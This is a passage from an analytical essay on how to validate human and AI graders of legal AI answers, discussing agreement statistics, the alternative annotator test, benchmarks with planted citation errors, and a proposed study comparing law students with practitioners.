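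Other studies make the same uneven comparison. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), an AI judge rated how satisfied the parties to 50 mediations would be. Its kappa with the majority of three legal experts was 0.358, compared with 0.344 among the experts themselves. The judge probably agreed with individual experts less than they agreed with one another, and even matching 0.344 would not be much of an achievement. How agreement with experts is defined can make an even larger difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, cites an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the experts' majority only 51% of the time.

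### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a fairer comparison. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items, and has four steps:

1. Set one person aside and treat the others as the reference.
2. For each item, work out whether the judge or the person set aside is closer to the others. A tie counts for both.
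3. Test whether the judge's success rate is significantly higher than the person's. Researchers can give the judge a head start because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the people are experts.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test to an AI judge of law exam answers, with no allowance in the judge's favour. Three experts, each with a Swiss master's degree in law and a doctorate finished or in progress, independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their average weighted kappa was 0.49, and two experts' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. The judge's score for each answer was the lowest given by three AI models. This score was closer than the first expert's to the average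 of the other two experts' scores on 36 of the 50 answers. It was closer than the second expert's on 34 and the third's on 37, so the judge won all three comparisons.

This is good evidence that the judge reflects the panel's collective view better than any one member does, which is useful when experts differ by two points. But Fan and colleagues also found that AI judges differed most from people on the answers where the people disagreed with one another. These borderline answers are where a second opinion would help most.

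A judge can pass the test and still be wrong about the law. Calderon and colleagues assume no gold labels are available, and prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the panel's majority verdict or average score. Suppose three graders all forget the forum-defendant rule and give the removal answer 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, although it deserves a 3. A judge that gives it an 8 is always at least as close to the other two graders as the grader who is set aside, while a judge that correctly gives it a 3 is always further away.

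A judge can even pass the test by flagging nothing. Suppose three graders each flag 12 of 100 answers, any two of them share only two flags, and all three never flag the same answer. Whichever grader is set aside, a judge that approves every answer without reading it matches the other two better than that grader does on the eight answers only that grader flagged, and equally well on the other 92. With 100 answers, this is enough to pass the test against all three graders without a head start. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, which developers would need whenever errors are rare.

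Something similar happened in their own data. On a set of news summaries, the model whose scores correlated least with the experts' (0.12) had the best average result against the experts, although no model passed the test on that set without worked examples in its instructions. They attribute this partly to unbalanced scores.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works when different people grade different items, such as when practitioners grade only answers in their own field. AI judges passed it in about half of the real-data trials. The test measures how well a judge preserves what the human graders have in common, so a mistake they all make still counts as correct.

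### When AI judges agree with one another

Some developers validate their AI judges only against other AI judges. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses exams for Brazilian magistrates, four AI judges ranked the models almost identically. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.984 out of 1. This agreement may reflect real differences in quality, as the paper suggests, but the judges would also agree if they all rewarded the same irrelevant feature.

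Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, compared how three human examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers, using the same grading regulation and reference answers. The examiners' alpha was 0.36, while the alpha for the three AI judges the team studied most closely was 0.77.

The difference came entirely from one of the three questions, whose answer depended on an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three answers reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule. The regulation includes no instructions for grading a correct result that omits the decisive provision. Two examiners gave these answers between 6 and 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

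Both readings are defensible, but 22 of the 26 AI judges scored in or near the lenient range, and three fell between the two ranges. The last, a small model, averaged 2.33 but did not consistently match the strict examiner's scores. The three judges' alpha is therefore high because they all scored with the lenient majority.

An AI that told the Nebraska company it could not remove the case, without mentioning section 1441(b)(2), would raise the same problem. A strict grader might say that no lawyer can rely on a conclusion without its legal basis. Anyone testing for missed exceptions may want that strictness, but as Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out, choosing a judge by its agreement with this panel would filter it out. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three answers and one strict examiner. Still, developers could accept more than one grade where the rules allow it. Nagl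 cites research in which judges chosen by comparison with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, and three AI judges rated how fully each step of the analysis covered the court's own reasoning. Agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. Each AI judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, with rank correlations of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

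The students' ratings are too noisy to support that conclusion. Most were 4s and 5s, so they did little to separate better analyses from worse ones. Treating alpha as the reliability of one student's ratings gives the average of three students a reliability of about 0.23. Two noisy measures of the same quality correlate at roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31. The judges' correlations are not far from this, so they are roughly what we would expect if the judges and students were rating the same thing. The judges may be responding to something else, but the experiment can't establish that.

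Raina and colleagues also tested whether checking the AI's prediction of the court's decision could replace grading its reasoning. Across 60 rated analyses, the correlation between the students' ratings and a correct prediction was 0.08. The reasoning averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Noisy ratings could hide a modest link here too, but the court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so an AI could be right that often by always predicting one. GPT-5.4 did no better than that under two of its three sets of instructions, and got one more case right under the third.

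### Averages and single answers

Han and colleagues compared the *LegalScope* judge with two practising lawyers on 280 analyses of real cases, ten from each of 28 models. The correlation between the judge's score and the lawyers' average was 0.31 for individual answers. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers averaged the scores for each model, which cancels out some of the noise.

Disagreement among the lawyers cannot explain a figure as low as 0.31, since their weighted kappa was between 0.56 and 0.68 on the three criteria. The judge did far better on exam questions, where it had a reference answer and its correlation with human reviewers was 0.91 for individual answers.

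Even the 0.70 correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because the judge and the lawyers agree on which models are terrible but much less on how to order the others. Their rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was 0.46. Two very weak models account for much of the difference between the two figures. The published averages, in which the judge's scores cover all 276 case prompts, give an ordinary correlation of about 0.81 for all 28 models and about 0.46 without those two.

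The judge is itself a version of GPT-5.5. It ranked two versions of GPT-5.5 first and second, while the lawyers ranked them ninth and seventh. The difference could be due to chance, because the lawyers graded only ten answers per model. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the models' names cannot rule out a preference for a familiar style.

A judge like this can help a developer separate strong models from weak ones, but a law firm cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer is safe to send to a client.

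### Whose grades to use

An AI judge calibrated to law students would probably miss some of the errors that students miss. This is an inference, because no study seems to have calibrated one AI judge to students and another to practitioners and compared the errors each one misses.

The clearest risk is that a developer will choose the worse of two judges because it agrees more with the human graders. In the earlier example, two students flag the same 4 of 20 faulty answers in a set of 100. A judge that flags all 20 faulty answers and no others would have a kappa of only 0.29 with the students, while a judge that flags only the same 4 would have a kappa of 1.0 despite missing the other 16.

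How much an AI judge inherits its graders' standards also depends on how developers use the grades. Checking a finished judge against students' grades does not change its verdicts, though it may lead developers to reject a good judge. Rewriting the judge's instructions until it matches the students, or showing it examples they have graded, builds their standards into it. Calderon and colleagues found that adding four examples with the panel's majority label often brought judges closer to the panel. If the panel misses an exception, the examples may therefore teach the judge to miss it too.

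Using practitioners instead does not remove the problem, because lawyers who still applied the rule from before *Holbein* would favour an AI judge that also applied it. A panel of people with different training is safer, provided that developers look at each person's grades and not just the majority's.

Disagreements between a judge and its human graders can also expose the humans' mistakes. In the example, the perfect judge differs from both students on 16 answers, and a specialist who checked only those would find every error the students missed. Nagl describes a study of US law exams in which a review of the largest gaps between a professor's grades and an AI's found mistakes by both. Checking disagreements works only if the judge does not share the graders' blind spot, which is a good reason not to train it on the same people's grades. A shared blind spot will show up only on answers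 with known errors. AI judges can miss serious errors. In a Polish study that Nagl also cites, an AI judge gave high marks to three judgments that the official examiners had failed.

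## Tests in which the errors or the right ranking are known in advance

If researchers already know which answers are wrong, they can easily tell when two students miss the same errors. They can plant errors in sound text, produce answers at several intended levels of quality, or use answers that an official examiner has marked. Graders then judge the answers without seeing the key. With planted errors, researchers can measure sensitivity (the share of faulty answers caught) and specificity (the share of sound answers passed) instead of inferring them from agreement.

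Planted errors also avoid a bias in collections of errors found in real output, which leave out the errors everybody missed. The TREC appeals had this bias because they corrected only verdicts that a team chose to contest.

### Errors planted in citations

Citations illustrate this method well because researchers can alter them precisely. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and put errors into half of those passages. They invented citations, attached the wrong case name to a real citation, changed page numbers, swapped a word or two inside quotations, and altered what a case had decided. The last kind is the closest to a legal mistake. In one brief, the lawyers wrote that certain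 rules could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge, and the researchers changed this to say that no private policy could support such a claim under Kansas law.

If a brief cites a case five times and only one citation has the wrong name, a checker can find the error by comparing them, without knowing any law. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the original citations and case names with the false ones everywhere they appeared in the brief. They gave a checker credit only for pointing to the altered words, not for objecting to something else in the passage.

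A senior expert reviewed 40 of the altered statements of law and agreed with the answer key's labels for 95% of them. The other two were borderline. An AI checker also flagged more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers in passages the key had labelled sound. Liu and colleagues corrected the key only for passages this checker had flagged, so any mistake it missed still counts as sound text.

The other 300 passages can be used to test agreement. In them, older AI models state what a case decided. They come from a dataset that treated a statement as sound if two responses from the same model were consistent. By that standard, 115 were sound. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found only 42 sound. At least 73 of the 115 consistent answers, or 63%, were therefore wrong.

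Verma (2026, *Is this Citation on Point?*) planted errors at three levels of difficulty. The easiest replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, the next used another case cited nearby, and the hardest changed only the page number within the right case. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easiest errors, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. A test with only easy errors would have made every system look excellent, and could do the same for human graders.

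Verma's results also show why the error-free passages matter. GPT-4o, an older model, caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37%. But GPT-4o also flagged 35% of the valid citations, against 4% for Opus. A test that counted only the errors caught would have ranked GPT-4o higher despite its false alarms. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) also includes both error-free paragraphs and paragraphs with a wrong page, volume or reporter (the series in which a case is published).

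Three legal analysts with litigation experience checked a sample of Verma's citations without seeing the answer key. Their verdicts matched the key 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The mismatches are hard to interpret because an analyst may have missed a planted error, or the substituted page may happen to support the claim.

All three analysts marked the same ten citations from the briefs and were unanimous on eight, yet kappa was −0.07 and AC1 was 0.85. This can happen only if all eight unanimous verdicts were the same and one analyst dissented from that verdict on each of the other two citations. Either nearly all ten citations were of one kind or the analysts could not tell the kinds apart, so the high AC1 is not evidence that they could.

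Application errors are harder to plant than citation errors, which can be planted by altering a word. To create the error in the removal answer, a researcher would have to delete the forum-defendant rule from a correct answer and rewrite the conclusion to match.

### Splitting an answer into units

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 incorrect or partly incorrect answers and added them to 150 existing ones, because the AI answers in their study were rarely wrong. They were testing a method that splits an answer about a contract into small units, each making one point. A grader marks each unit as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds units for anything important that is missing. The method came from interviews with four lawyers, who described checking a colleague's work in much the same way.

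Two legal experts first marked each answer on a five-point scale, and their marks for correctness matched 77% of the time. With the units, agreement on correctness rose to 88%, or from 115 answers to 132 by the counts for each type of contract. Agreement on relevance rose only from 53% to 54%.

Enguehard and colleagues do not show whether the experts also caught more errors. They do not report how many of the 20 constructed answers the experts caught with either method, and the agreement figures cover 150 answers, which suggests that they leave those 20 out. Two graders can reach 88% agreement by passing nearly everything when most answers are right. The change in scoring may also have raised agreement. On the five-point scale, the experts disagree if one marks an answer "mostly correct" and the other marks it "completely correct", but that difference may disappear when they only have to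 say whether each unit is right.

Splitting might well help with some application errors. The removal answer would become four units, covering section 1332, the parties' home states, the sum in dispute and the claim that the company can remove the case. A grader would have to mark the last unit separately and could not accept it just because the other three are correct. But a grader who has never heard of the forum-defendant rule would still mark all four correct. Reporting the experts' verdicts on the 20 wrong answers, before and after splitting, would have given a first indication of whether it helps, though 20 errors are too few to detect anything but a large improvement.

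### Answers built at three levels of quality

The largest legal experiment of this type is *JudgmentBench* (2026), which concerns ranking. Yang, Chen and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers, nearly all of them practising, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms and the rest came through a data company. The lawyers graded AI work on 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a client email about a merger or outlining a reply brief.

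Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. It wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level. An attorney with more than 30 years in practice thought the differences between levels resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The researchers deliberately kept these differences modest, rejecting methods that produced clearer gaps because they might have made the comparisons too easy. An AI judge preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs.

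For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair of the same three. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. The researchers pooled the results for each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.91 for the pairwise choices and 0.15 for the rubric scores. The choices were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for the rubric scores.

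The 0.91 comes from pooling many lawyers' choices, and a single lawyer's choice was much less reliable. It matched the intended order 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The equivalent figure for rubric scores was 54%.) About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people are each right 67% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A benchmark that uses one lawyer per comparison would be right only 67% of the time.

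Agreement between individual lawyers would have been a poor guide to this result. Comparison was the method that recovered the order, yet two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. On the 206 occasions when gradings overlapped, the lawyers using rubrics reached a reliability of 0.44, which Yang and colleagues call moderate, though this figure is on a different scale from the 55%.

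The formula that Spencer used for juries estimates accuracy from agreement, assuming that everyone is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently. Here the estimate can be checked against the true accuracy, which is rarely possible. The 55% agreement gives an estimate of 66%, very close to the true 67%. Independence was an unusually safe assumption here because the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers, so the same passage could not mislead them all.

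### What the lawyers may have been responding to

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent answer but had the model rewrite the weaker one to be the longer of the two. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

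If being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time at equal length. Roughly two-thirds of its original advantage would then be associated with length. Some of this may reflect more useful analysis in the rewritten answers rather than a bias towards long ones. But a test of whether lawyers recognise good legal work should not let them succeed by picking the longer document.

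The results by experience are awkward for anyone who expects senior lawyers to be the best graders:

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Pairwise choices matching the intended order | Rubric scores matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 75% | 65% |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 74% | 56% |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 68% | 56% |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 69% | 51% |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 64% | 55% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 56% | 51% |

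The lawyers with 20 or more years' experience did little better than chance, but there were only seven of them, so one or two unusual people could have changed the figure a lot. They may also have cared less about length, or wanted something other than the six qualities in the instructions. Preferring a two-page memo to a five-page one, for example, is not a legal mistake. The trend cannot be extended to students, because none took part.

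The main objection to the design is that the instructions moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas a real draft might be thorough and clear but wrong on one point. The level also did not guarantee legal accuracy. An "intermediate" answer may have been thin but correct, and an "excellent" one may have contained an application error. If the model had written a long, nuanced answer saying that the Nebraska company could remove the case, and a short one saying that it could not, a lawyer who chose the short one would have counted as wrong.

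The same objection weakens the case against rubrics. When graders compared two answers on a single criterion, they gave both the same points about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics may have been too coarse, but two answers that both state the forum-defendant rule should both get the points for it. The experiment is good evidence that pairwise choices detect overall differences in quality that these rubrics miss, but it provides little evidence about which method is better at catching a missed exception.

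### An official result as the key

Researchers who use an official examiner's marks don't have to construct errors or a ranking themselves. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three AI models in the 2025 exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the exam's case under the candidates' time limit. The official committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers then gave the same judgments to an AI judge, GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

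| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total | AI judge's total | Committee, use of legal provisions | AI judge, use of legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

For language and style, the committee gave the two better judgments 7 out of 10 and the AI judge gave them 8. The gap between their marks came from the law and the reasoning. The committee found invented provisions, real ones applied to the wrong point and, in the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote, a legal problem that the case did not contain. It considered Claude's final decision largely correct, so a grader who checked only the result might have passed that judgment despite its reasoning.

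The AI judge had the correct analysis available, but a reference answer does not help a grader who fails to compare it with the text. The same surface polish can also mislead people. According to Karp and colleagues, even the committee was impressed at first glance and found the faults only on closer reading.

The test used one case, three judgments and a single AI judge that is now obsolete, so the size of the gap is not evidence about current models. The committee marked the judgments after the real exam had finished and probably knew that AI had written them. This may have lowered the models' marks, but it does not explain the citation of a nonexistent provision.

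Official marks can be an unreliable answer key when the law or the marking rules leave room for argument. In the Thai study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, one examiner gave an answer 1 out of 10 because it left out the decisive exception, and another gave it an 8. If only one examiner had marked the script, as often happens, the official result could have been a clear fail or a comfortable pass. Official marks are most useful as a key when the examiners also list the errors they found, because other people can check the list.

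### A test of students against practitioners

None of these tests compares law students with practitioners. Williams observes that studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to catch the failure. An experiment to measure that likelihood for application errors would need matched answers, a verified answer key and enough graders.

In a matched pair, a faulty answer and a sound one differ only in the error. In the removal example, moving the defendant from Nebraska to Iowa makes the AI's "yes" right and changes almost nothing else. The two versions have the same length, tone and citations, so a preference for long answers can't help a grader. Each grader should see only one version, because seeing both would reveal what is being tested. The set should also include answers that omit conditions, misread facts or wrongly apply exceptions, in several fields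 of law.

Two specialists with plenty of time and a legal database should confirm from legal authority that each planted error is an error and that each twin is sound. Graders should then work alone, without knowing who wrote the answers or how many are faulty, and say what is wrong with any answer they fail. As in LePhantomCite, a flag should count only if it identifies the planted error, so failing the removal answer because it lacks a disclaimer would not count. Any complaint about something else should go back to the specialists, who may have overlooked a real error.

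"Student" and "practitioner" are too broad as groups. Students who have just taken civil procedure should be separate from those who haven't, and litigators separate from tax lawyers. If the answers cover several fields, the same person can grade some as a specialist and others as a generalist. A tax lawyer who catches most tax errors but few procedural ones would show that knowledge of the field matters more than years in practice. Because both results come from the same person, differences in general carefulness between graders can't explain the gap.

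For each group, the researchers would report sensitivity and specificity. The number of graders depends mainly on how small a difference the study has to detect. A standard formula gives the number of judgments on faulty answers that each group needs:

judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' sensitivities. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 60% from 80% takes 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80 judgments per group. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290.

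Those judgments have to be independent, and ten judgments by one person are not. A careful grader tends to be careful throughout. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of faulty answers each grader sees and r is the correlation between one grader's results. With a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess until someone runs a pilot, the requirements for telling 60% from 80% are:

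| Faulty answers per grader | Judgments needed per group | Graders needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 79 |
| 5 | 110 | 22 |
| 10 | 149 | 15 |
| 20 | 227 | 12 |

Having each person grade 20 faulty answers instead of 10 reduces the number of graders needed by only three. The study also needs many different errors, because 150 judgments on the same two errors would mostly show how hard those two were. Forty errors, with each grader seeing a different ten, would be a reasonable start.

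A test with a higher share of faulty answers takes less grading time but is less realistic. Half the passages in LePhantomCite contain an error, and graders who find an error in every second answer will start looking harder than they normally would. If one answer in five is faulty, a grader has to read 50 answers to see ten faulty ones, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each. Fifteen students and fifteen practitioners would need about 250 hours in total, far less than the 10,000 hours that went into MAUD.

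A benchmark developer who cannot pay for that can still test its current graders. Nagl reports that in some high-stakes exams, scripts with known scores are slipped into the graders' piles to catch anyone whose standards are drifting. A developer could do something similar for legal AI by planting 20 errors in the answers. A grader who caught 16 of them would have a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 58% to 92%, and one who caught 4 would have an interval of 8% to 42%. These intervals are too wide to rank two decent graders, but the test would identify both of the students who agreed perfectly and missed 16 errors out of 20.
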